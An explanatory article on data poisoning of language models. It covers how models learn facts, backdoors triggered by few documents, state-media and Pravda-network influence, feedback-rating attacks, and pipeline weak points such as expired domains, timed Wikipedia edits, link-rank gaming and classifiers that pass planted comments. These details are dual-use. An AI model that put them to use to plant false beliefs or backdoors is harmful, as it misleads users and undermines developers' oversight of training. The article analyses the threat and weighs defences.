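# Poisoning training data to change what a language model takes to be true

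## How a language model learns facts and what it means to poison them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, called a corpus, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which many people now consult as they would an encyclopedia. Developers take most of the corpus from the public web, and many start from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages.

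Data poisoning means placing text or feedback in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Outsiders have some influence over training data because it includes text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Some poisoners want to cause a hidden malfunction, while others want to change what the model states as fact. For example, a ministry might want chatbots to repeat its account of a war, or a manufacturer a flattering figure about its product. How far they succeed depends on how a model learns facts.

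### Learning by exposure

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Training on a page that says the capital of France is Paris raises the probability of "Paris" after "the capital of France is" and similar phrases. Because the probabilities must add up to one, those of "Lyon" and "Marseille" fall slightly.

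Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process step by step. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued training them on its original data, inserting short passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Because the subjects were invented, the model could learn about them only from these passages. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, or only once. After each step, they measured the log probability the model gave to the key words in test sentences.

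Every exposure produced a jump, and after every jump the gain began to drain away. Word-for-word repetition gave bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and by the end of the measurement, at step 2,000, the two kinds of repetition had reached a similar level. The forgetting followed a regular curve. Write R for the share of the gain that survives t steps after the last peak; then between two later moments

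ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁),

with the constant a somewhere between 0.14 and 0.26 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and mostly lower for paraphrases than for duplicates. The loss is fast at first and then slows. Chang and colleagues inferred a "learnability threshold" from the curve: if mentions of a fact lie too far apart in the training data, each gain has gone before the next arrives, and the model never comes to produce the fact however long training lasts. They offer this as a hypothesis, extrapolated from a controlled experiment. If it holds, a planted claim has to keep turning up throughout training, and a large total that arrives in one burst may fade.

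Later work is consistent with this picture and adds detail. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, a model could answer questions about a fact only if several differently worded statements of it had appeared in pretraining. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted paraphrased documents about 2,048 invented facts. Accuracy started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about as much as the one before. They also found that knowledge transferred poorly between languages, which matters to anyone planting text in one language to change answers in another. In a small model trained on English and Arabic, when a question was asked in one language, an exposure in the other counted as only 0.9% of an exposure in the same language. With 7 billion parameters,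 the figure was still only 5.9%.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. A control program added or withheld texts about invented entities depending on the model's current knowledge of them. Four source texts took up 26 million tokens in all, or about 6.5 million each (0.003% of the training data). The model reached 25% accuracy on questions about their content. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that the program varied the amount of text throughout training and that a small language model wrote the passages, which may have made them less informative than natural ones.

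*LMEnt* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact is mentioned does not by itself explain when a model learns or forgets it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied continual pretraining, where developers train an existing model further on newer or specialised text. It found that a small model's recall of new facts peaked after three to five passes over the documents and then collapsed. Entities already frequent in the original corpus were the easiest to update, while training had almost no effect on what the model recalled about entities it had rarely seen.

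### What it means for a model to believe something

"Belief", applied to a model, carries no claim about inner experience. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define it as a learned preference between competing answers, and they measure it by the difference

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

If the answer has several tokens, its log probability is the sum over those tokens. A positive difference counts as a correct belief and a negative one as a poisoned belief. One of their test items pairs Paris with Marseille as the capital of France, and it will serve to show three ways of testing:

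- **Likelihood comparison.** Give the model "The capital of France is" and compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Marseille" as continuations.
- **Multiple choice.** List four cities under the letters A to D and see which letter the model prefers.
- **Open question.** Ask for the capital, let the model write, and have a person or another model grade the reply.

A likelihood test can disagree with the answers a model generates, partly because the test checks only whether the true answer is more probable than the false one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris a probability of 0.90 and Marseille 0.001, a difference in natural logarithms of 6.8. Poisoning changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.20. The difference is now 0.4, which is still positive, so the model passes the test, but if it samples words in proportion to these probabilities,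 it will name Marseille one time in five. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) report a real case in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. After they trained a very small model on false capitals, the margin for facts that still passed the likelihood test fell from 18.4 to 0.15 logarithmic units per token.

The scoring rule can also distort results. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a summed log probability favours short answers, because every extra token lowers it, and phrases that are common whatever the question. Dividing by length corrects the first bias, and subtracting the answer's log probability without the question corrects the second. Even then, two wordings with the same meaning can score differently (*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026). Churina and colleagues use the sum, while Tian and Rizoiu use the average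 per token, so the same model could in principle pass one test and fail the other.

Multiple choice tests recognition, which is often easier than recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia, both in the order the source gave them and in reverse. The models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. *Chronologic* (2026) offered reasoning models their own earlier wrong answers next to the right one, and all the models rejected their own mistakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that the options can also give away the answer, since models can often pick the right one without seeing the question.

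A wrong answer to an open question is weak evidence that the fact is missing, since *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) shows that the correct answer may be among the model's improbable outputs. To separate storage from access, Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in something like its original context, and known only if the model answers differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models they tested had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without extra reasoning before the answer. The models did worst on little-known facts. A planted claim that appears in few documents is also little known, so a model may store it in its weights but seldom state it.

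The measured effect of false training data can also depend heavily on how the model's answers are used. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", a thousand for each country. In direct likelihood tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, and it picked the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games. A second experiment used real Facebook posts that had inflated the number of arson arrests in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires to more than 180. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

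For these reasons, a single test is weak evidence that a model believes something. The word "belief" is better reserved for a preference that stays stable across differently worded questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also require the model to apply the claim in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents true statements. One of their models, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the false law in physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it.

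### Four aims, two of which change what a model knows

An attacker may want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced one such attack, in which a trigger string made the model repeat its prompt. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can answer as before, so the attack need not change what the model otherwise takes to be true. The much-quoted figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) takes that figure from earlier work.

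Adding a claim about a subject with few reliable pages, called a data void, changes the facts a model learns, because the claim doesn't have to compete with an established answer. The subject may be, for example, an obscure person or a recent event. The experiments with invented entities come closest to this case.

Reversing a well-attested fact is harder, because the planted answer has to outweigh one that the corpus already supports many times. It is also the clearest case of changed knowledge. Churina and colleagues achieved it in continual pretraining. When at least 90% of the training items were false, more than 55% of the models' answers were false. However, their training text contained only true and false versions of the tested facts, which makes it very unlike the open web.

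Slocum and colleagues sort false claims by how much evidence there is against them: events after the model's training data ends, earlier events that the data contradicts, technical claims that look plausible ("Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane"), and claims that contradict basic science. Training a model on generated documents usually produced robust beliefs in the first three kinds of claim but brittle beliefs in the fourth. Here too, the researchers chose the training text themselves, and half of it consisted of documents supporting the false claim.

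The remaining aim is to bias the model's evaluations. Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then compared the likelihood of sentences that were identical except for the name. A model that favours one aircraft maker has acquired a preference on a question with no correct answer, so the bias is a poor example of changed knowledge. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the planted sentences gave reasons such as safety and reliability, and a sentence about a safety record is a factual claim. Enough of these sentences could give the model a false belief as well as a preference.

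### Where planted text enters, and how retrieval differs

Graf and colleagues describe how a planted text gets from the web into pretraining data. Someone first has to put the text on a page, either on their own site or through a comment box on someone else's. A crawler then has to fetch that page. During curation, software extracts the plain text from the page's code, removes duplicates, and discards pages that fail rules about length, language or quality. Only the remaining text goes into pretraining.

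After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. Poisoned examples can enter during this post-training too, and if a developer trains on ratings from the public, users can poison the data without placing text in the web crawl. Poisoned web text can also enter later if the developer continues pretraining on newly collected pages.

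The web route is slow because its steps run in sequence. A page published today does not change the weights of any existing model. A crawler has to collect the page, a developer has to include that crawl in a corpus, and the model then has to go through training, post-training and release. The page can drop out at several of these points. The attacker controls none of the dates and may not see any result until the finished model is public. The attacker also cannot choose whether the text appears early or late in the training run. The timing may matter because what a model gains from a text fades as training continues, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found that statistical marks they had hidden in the data were easier to detect in the model if they came late in training.

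Retrieval involves none of these steps. When a user asks a question, a chatbot with web search fetches pages and puts them in the model's input without changing its weights. A false page can affect an answer as soon as the search system finds it, and its influence ends when the system stops fetching it. In November 2020, Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading online sources, an episode that Tian and Rizoiu place in this category. The fault lay in the choice of sources and did not require anyone to have altered the training data.

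Models also tend to treat facts in the prompt differently from facts learned in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the instructions of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. When the model accepted one, it almost always named the instructions as the source, whereas models trained on documents about the fact stated it as their own knowledge. But this difference doesn't reliably show where a model got a fact, because training can change it. After training on documents about ten thousand other facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, the same model accepted new facts from the prompt without naming the source in 86% of simple tests, up from 9%. A false answer from a chatbot with search on is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training data, since it may have come from the search results. Asking again with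 search off is a better test, if the product allows it.

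## Four views of how far planted text can change a model

Researchers disagree about how dangerous planted text is, partly because they have different attackers in mind. The attacker may be a lone operator with a few hundred pages, a propaganda network, a government that controls most of a country's newspapers, or an ordinary user of the chatbot. Four views cover most of the published argument, and few people hold only one.

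### Poisoning is cheap and practical

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make the case for alarm in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Nobody can check billions of web-collected examples by hand, and developers have accepted this because neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error. But an attacker's errors all push the model towards the same mistake, and in earlier experiments a tiny number of them were enough to produce it.

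An attacker also needs access to the data, which researchers had assumed in hundreds of earlier papers. Carlini and colleagues concluded that someone with little money and no inside knowledge could get it, because dataset publishers often reveal which pages they will collect and sometimes when. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If an address on the list lapses, its next owner decides what later users receive from it. Graf and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary websites with comment sections, where the attacker doesn't have to own the site.

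The next premise is about how much text an attacker must plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor took about the same number of documents whatever the size of the model and its corpus. They conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a bigger corpus offers more places to put text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. Researchers used to express the size of a pretraining attack as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because even a tenth of a percent of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

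Finally, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the damage is hard to undo. If a chatbot retrieves pages from a propaganda site, its developer can block the site. But once the site's text has shaped the weights, DFRLab argues, the only way to remove its influence is to retrain the model from scratch, at great expense. A backdoor may also go unnoticed for a long time, since ordinary tests don't contain the trigger.

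The premises about size and access are the best supported. The one about quantity is narrower than often assumed, because Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, such as a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. They did not establish whether more complex behaviour takes more documents, or whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The models in their study wrote normally unless the trigger appeared, though DFRLab cites the study as proof that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. The claim about repair also looks too strong, since further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the study's backdoors.

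### Filtering, true text and later training blunt the attack

Much of the public alarm concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes an enormous amount of text. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. The network is suspected of publishing so much to shape chatbots' answers, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls LLM grooming.

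In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) accept that chatbots sometimes cite Pravda sites but dispute that this is because propagandists have reshaped the models. They argue that a user meets a claim from these sites only when the user asks a very specific question, reputable outlets have published little on the subject, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. If propagandists had reshaped the models, they reason, references to Pravda sites would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. In their audit, the references appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure claims, which suggests that the chatbots had found nothing better to cite.

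Alyukov and colleagues would therefore work to fill data voids with good journalism and research. They also point out that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that panic about disinformation can reduce trust in accurate reporting and increase support for repressive laws.

This is a good argument about retrieval, but it barely applies to pretraining, because the chatbots in the audit could search the web. Pretraining had also had little time to have an effect. DFRLab found that Common Crawl began archiving the English-language Pravda site in quantity only in November 2024, five months before the audit. Grooming and data voids can also occur together. A sensible groomer would choose a subject with few reliable pages, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a void on purpose.

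Researchers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worked with Souly on the backdoor study. In its summary of that work, the company argues that the main difficulty in poisoning pretraining data is getting any chosen text into a developer's corpus, rather than supplying enough documents. The attack must then survive post-training and any defences the developer adds. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to a text first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model.

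Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some evidence from outside the company also supports it. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, filters discarded most of the planted comments, and post-training removed more of the resulting bias from larger models than from smaller ones. But the defender's advantage helps little if a developer doesn't look for planted text. Graf and colleagues note that the usual filters assess the quality of whole documents and don't distinguish a page's main text from what visitors have added.

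Some developers do check their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its pretraining data. They argue for treating Russian text more strictly than other text because Russian law bans material that contradicts the official account, which leaves only one viewpoint on some topics on the Russian-language web.

Accurate pages on a subject also protect a model, because a planted claim has to outweigh them. This protection is absent in a data void, where few or no such pages exist.

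### The influence that counts belongs to institutions

Someone who controls a large share of the text on a subject can influence what a model learns about it without secretly planting anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about governments in *State media control influences large language models*. Training takes vast amounts of text, so developers collect what is free and easy to reach. Traditional producers of high-quality text are making it harder to get, while governments have always given theirs away, and state outlets often have no paywall because they are under less pressure to earn money. Censorship also removes text that would contradict the government. As a result, much of what a model can read about an authoritarian country's politics, in that country's language, follows the official line. The researchers' article for general readers in Good Authority,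 *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, makes the point that political and social institutions help decide what text exists for a model to learn from.

The model then repeats the official line without naming its source, which Waight and colleagues compare to laundering. A reader who distrusts a state newspaper may accept the same claim from a chatbot that seems neutral.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. These conditions aren't specific to governments. The researchers also mention companies, interest groups and religious denominations, and in a small additional study of vaccine schedules they found signs that public health communication can influence models too.

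Blocking official websites would not remove this influence. In the Chinese training data that Waight and colleagues examined, most of the text that matched state-coordinated articles came from sites other than known government or news domains, because the wording had spread across the web. The influence also doesn't require a plan to change models. The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence chatbots in the past, though they expect governments to try now that the incentive is clear. Data poisoning involves an aim to change the model, so much of what they describe is not data poisoning, even if it has the same effect on a user.

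Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, add evidence on where the conditions hold. State media make up a tiny part of the English web text they examined but a substantial part of the text in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur and Belarusian. They also found that publishers have begun to block web crawlers, and that among state-funded media, editorially independent outlets block them far more often than controlled ones. This blocking increases the share of the corpus that comes from outlets that still allow crawlers.

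Waight and colleagues base their argument on their studies taken together, and concede that each one alone has other possible explanations. They cannot see what commercial developers train on. Most of their tests measure how favourably a model describes a government, and a shift in that is closer to a biased opinion than to a changed belief about a fact.

### User feedback is the easier way in

Many chatbots let users rate answers as good or bad, and some developers use these ratings for preference training, which makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less so. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) reject three reasons why developers have regarded this practice as low-risk.

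One view is that a single user's ratings have little effect because everyone else's outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues reply that ordinary ratings are mostly about other things. They argue that a thousand votes on recipes and essays do nothing to cancel a hundred votes for a particular false claim, so the number of malicious votes should matter more than their share of the total. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results.

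They found that preference training could change which factual statement a model preferred, contrary to another reassurance, that it affects only tone, style and willingness to answer. A user can also influence what the model says through the wording of a request, then reward a false statement when it appears. The resulting training example consists of the model's own words and a real user's approval. This weakens the remaining reassurance, that users can only rate the model's answers and cannot write them.

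An attacker who works this way needs no website, doesn't have to wait for a crawler, and avoids the filters that developers apply to web pages. Hillel and colleagues contrast their attack with pretraining poisoning, which they class among attacks that require privileged access. Carlini's and Graf's work undermines that contrast, because anyone can leave a comment or buy a lapsed web address. The feedback attack works only if the developer trains on users' ratings and fails to screen out the malicious ones, so whether feedback is more vulnerable than pretraining data depends on the developer. Hillel and colleagues could not examine the safeguards of commercial systems.

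Their evidence on facts is also mixed. The attack was much more effective when the model chose between two statements than when it wrote its own answer, which falls short of a stable belief. The attack did better at making a model write insecure code, possibly because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely.

### Where the views fit together

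These positions conflict less than they seem to. A backdoor's trigger can be a string that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean page contradicts the planted ones. By contrast, an enormous number of pages would contradict a false claim about the capital of France. That difference may explain why a fixed number of documents is enough for a backdoor, but it leaves open whether the same number could change what a model takes to be true about a well-known fact. Anthropic can therefore consistently think that defenders have the advantage, even though it helped to show that backdoors require few planted documents.

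If accurate pages protect a model by outnumbering false ones, a powerful institution can remove that protection, as a government does when it silences its critics. TildeOpen's developers filter their data because they accept both points. Graf and colleagues likewise expect attackers to saturate a language more easily when it has little web text. A data void creates the same weakness on an obscure subject, because few people have written about it.

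Someone can believe that poisoning web text is hard but poisoning feedback is easy, since cleaning web text doesn't remove poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence from the opposing view, Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion of the training data.

What remains is a dispute about how much a small outsider can do to a fact that many sources support, and about where defenders should spend their effort. They could screen web pages for planted passages, pay for journalism on neglected subjects, examine who produces the text in each language, or vet users' ratings. The choice depends on six questions:

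- **Does planted text get into the corpus?** Carlini and Graf think that enough of it can. Anthropic regards this as the attacker's main obstacle. For a large institution the obstacle hardly exists, because developers collect its text anyway.
- **How much is needed?** Souly's results favour a fixed number of documents, at least for backdoors. Waight and colleagues stress a critical mass of text, and the argument from competing evidence also makes the balance between true and false text important.
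- **Do models cross-check what they read?** A model that tests a new claim against the rest of its training text would resist an isolated falsehood. It might still accept one that hundreds of newspapers repeat on a government's orders, since coordinated repetition can look like corroboration.
- **Does the effect last?** DFRLab treats poisoned weights as permanently compromised until the developer retrains the model. Anthropic counts post-training among the attacker's obstacles.
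- **What has happened in practice?** Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. Since then, researchers have looked for the effects of the Pravda network and of state media, and they disagree about how much of what they found comes from training.
- **Can users do it more easily?** Hillel and colleagues have shown that ratings can change a small open model's answers. It is harder to tell whether a commercial developer's handling of feedback would let the same thing happen.

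## How text reaches a training corpus, and what ranking and filtering remove

How hard it is to get planted text into the training data depends on where the attacker puts it and on the pipeline, the series of programs that turns raw web pages into a training corpus. Developers built these programs mainly to save computing time and raise test scores, and hardly any step checks whether a page's claims are true.

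### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues worked out two attacks, one of which is to buy expired domains that are still on a dataset's list, so that later users download whatever the new owner puts there. The team priced this attack for ten datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day of its release because it had taken nearly a year to compile and some of the domains had expired by then. To learn whether anyone still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000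 images for each of ten target labels. The model mislabeled the chosen picture in six of the ten cases.

This attack matters less for facts in text. The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions. A text archive such as Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a site's new owner can't alter copies already made and, like any other site owner, has to wait for the next crawl.

A good defence is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to each address. The download tool can then discard any file whose fingerprint has changed. Six datasets have added hashes since Carlini's team contacted their maintainers, and the team added the check to the most popular download tool. But files also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing, so the check discards harmless files too. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were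 still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints. The makers of LAION-400M therefore left the check optional. Three more datasets were released without hashes after the first version of the paper appeared.

The other attack uses Wikipedia and is much more relevant to planting false facts. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and offers developers regular snapshots instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves each article as it stood when the software copied it. The copying follows a published schedule and a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when an article will be copied and edit it shortly before, leaving volunteers too little time to correct it.

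Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English edition could get into a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison, and in the worst case the figure was 25.3%. The estimates leave out account blocks and limits on the rate of editing, which would lower them. But they also assume only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

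The team proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from an edit of this kind. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy helps against an edit that nobody notices, such as a wrong date in an article that few people read.

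The effect of a successful edit depends on how the developer uses Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a recent version of the open model OLMo, reports that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the tokens in pretraining. The copy dated from March 2023, so it contained no later edits. But the developers then ran a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected and rewritten text, 3% of which was questions and answers generated from Wikipedia passages. A source can therefore have more influence on training than its size suggests, and have it late in the run, when the model has less time to forget.

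### Link ranking and what Common Crawl fetches

A page planted on the open web can enter most open corpora only through Common Crawl, which supplied 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Graf and colleagues note that two other widely used open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, consist entirely of Common Crawl data.

Common Crawl can't fetch the whole web, which is in effect endless because servers generate many pages on request. It therefore needs a way to decide which domains deserve its effort, and it uses the links between them. Its main measure is harmonic centrality. On Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page, the score of a domain v is

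H(v) = Σ 1 / d(v, u), summed over every other domain u,

where d(v, u) is the distance between the two domains, counted in links. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds a half, and so on. The better-known alternative, PageRank, passes importance along links, so that a page scores highly if important pages link to it. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate with link farms, which are groups of sites set up to link to one another.

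One link from a well-connected site can raise a site's score far more than a thousand links from new sites. Suppose, using invented figures, that a propagandist creates 1,000 new sites that all link to a main site. They add 1,000 to its score. Now suppose a famous newspaper links to the main site, and 30 million domains lie three links from the newspaper. Those domains now lie at most four links from the main site, and together they contribute at least 30 million ÷ 4 = 7.5 million to its score. The measure doesn't account for why the newspaper linked to the site, so an article that exposes a propaganda site may raise its rank by linking to it. A lapsed domain may also keep some of its rank under a new owner, because other sites still link to it.

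*Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) described a ranked list of hosts that would help the crawler find new parts of the web. In a 2022 mailing-list thread titled *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained that the project needs ranks for many millions of domains to "steer" the crawler. Greg Lindahl added in the same thread that the crawler takes links from sitemaps only for "important" domains. A sitemap lists a site's pages for crawlers, which makes a large site much easier to collect.

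According to Common Crawl, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive's page counts, because its crawler follows sites' instructions to stay out and is designed not to overload their servers. The ranking favors accurate sites only to the extent that people link to them more often than to inaccurate ones. This probably offers some protection against a new site full of fabrications, but it offers little against a large state broadcaster, which many sites link to.

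### From crawl to training mix

*Olmo 3* documents what happens to pages fetched by Common Crawl, including any that contain false claims, in Dolma 3, the model's pretraining corpus. Dolma 3 draws on 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024.

| Step | What the software tests | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Which parts of the page's code are readable text | 252.6 billion |
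| Blocklists, simple rules and language filter | Address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, whether the text is English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Whether an identical document exists | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Whether an almost identical document exists | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Whether long passages also occur elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
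| Selection by topic and quality | Subject, and resemblance to text chosen as good | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction separates a web page's readable content from menus, scripts and layout code. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the study behind the DCLM corpus, compared two extraction tools with the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the output of either tool scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of standard tests than models trained on the ready-made text. The two tools gave similar results, so the researchers chose the one that ran eight times faster. An attacker's planted text passes this step if the tool treats it as content.

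The blocklist in Dolma 3 covers spam and pornography, so a propaganda site passes unless someone has listed it as one of these. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A fluent false article passes these rules, while a page of accurate figures may fail because it contains too few letters. The language filter removes everything that isn't in English, whether or not it is true.

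Deduplication hinders an attacker more, though its purpose is to avoid wasting training time on repeated text. If someone puts the same article on a thousand websites, the corpus keeps one copy. Among near-identical documents, the software keeps the one crawled most recently, whether or not it is accurate. But software that compares wording can't detect the repetition when a thousand different articles make the same claim. Those articles are also more useful to the attacker than copies, because models learn a fact better when it is stated in different ways.

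Deduplication also removes information about how many copies a document had, which can indicate its quality. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which documents with many copies tended to be of higher quality. The model's developers accepted this loss because they planned to reintroduce repetition later, for documents that their quality classifier scored highly.

The classifier is a small program trained on two sets of text. The set of good examples contained question-and-answer material and conversations with chatbots, including simple explanations that Reddit users had written for one another. The other set was a sample of ordinary web text. The classifier learned which words and phrases distinguish the two sets, and it scores each new document by how closely it resembles the good examples. A clear, confident explanation of something false can therefore score as high as a true one.

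Graf and colleagues took a copy of a real web page, added a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and ran the page through Dolma 3's filters. Its quality score was about 300 times the threshold for its topic. The absurd comment didn't keep an otherwise acceptable page below the threshold, though a score for the whole page doesn't show that the classifier rated the comment itself highly.

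This weakness may become more important as developers rely more on classifiers. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that, for both FineWeb and DCLM, filtering with classifiers produced much better models than using simple rules alone. The developers of another corpus, Nemotron-CC, stopped applying the simple rules to pages that their classifiers had already selected, which kept more text without lowering the models' scores.

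After scoring, the developers decide how often the model will see each document. *Olmo 3* sorts pages into 24 topics with a tool from *Organize the Web* (2025) and divides each topic into 20 levels of quality. Its example drops the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and includes the top 5% seven times. A planted article that reached the top level would regain some of the repetition that deduplication removed. Because a model needs repeated exposure to learn a fact, the quality score affects both whether a planted claim enters the training data and how strongly the model learns it.

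To set the balance between topics, the developers trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions. They then estimated which mixture would do best on average. That mixture gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than these subjects have on the web. Academic papers and other documents from a separate crawl supplied a further 13.6% of the tokens, and Graf's estimate for comments doesn't cover this route.

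Truth affects the choice of mixture indirectly, because the test questions have correct answers. A mixture that taught models many falsehoods about the tested subjects should lower their scores. The same applies to the choice of filters. *Dolma* (2024), the report on an earlier version of the corpus, justified its filters by showing that a small model did better on tests as the developers added each one. But these experiments compare whole topics and whole filters. A few hundred pages about an obscure politician would not change the scores, because no test question is about that politician.

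Rewriting is the last step that can alter a claim. Developers increasingly use a language model to turn web text into cleaner prose or exercises. The Olmo developers had a model convert Reddit posts and comments from forums on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining data. This conversion gives the material more authority, since a stranger's remark can reach the model being trained as the correct answer to a quiz question. A false remark survives if the rewriting model doesn't correct it, and developers may not have instructed it to.

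Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives a simpler kind of rewriting. They planted different kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. A second model checked what was left of the planted claims. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. The nonsense text used in one type of backdoor survived in only 1.2%, and in another attack the trigger survived in 6.7%.

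This result makes sense because a paraphrasing model preserves meaning and discards odd strings of characters. Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors than against false statements. The claims in the test were comparisons, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. Blatant factual errors might survive less often if the rewriting model recognised them, but the experiment didn't test this.

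### The odds for a planted comment

An attacker can avoid the problem of link ranking by commenting on a site that crawlers already visit. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a corpus like Dolma 3, by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

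The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release from late 2025. The researchers searched the pages' code for signs of comment systems and found them on 3.4%.

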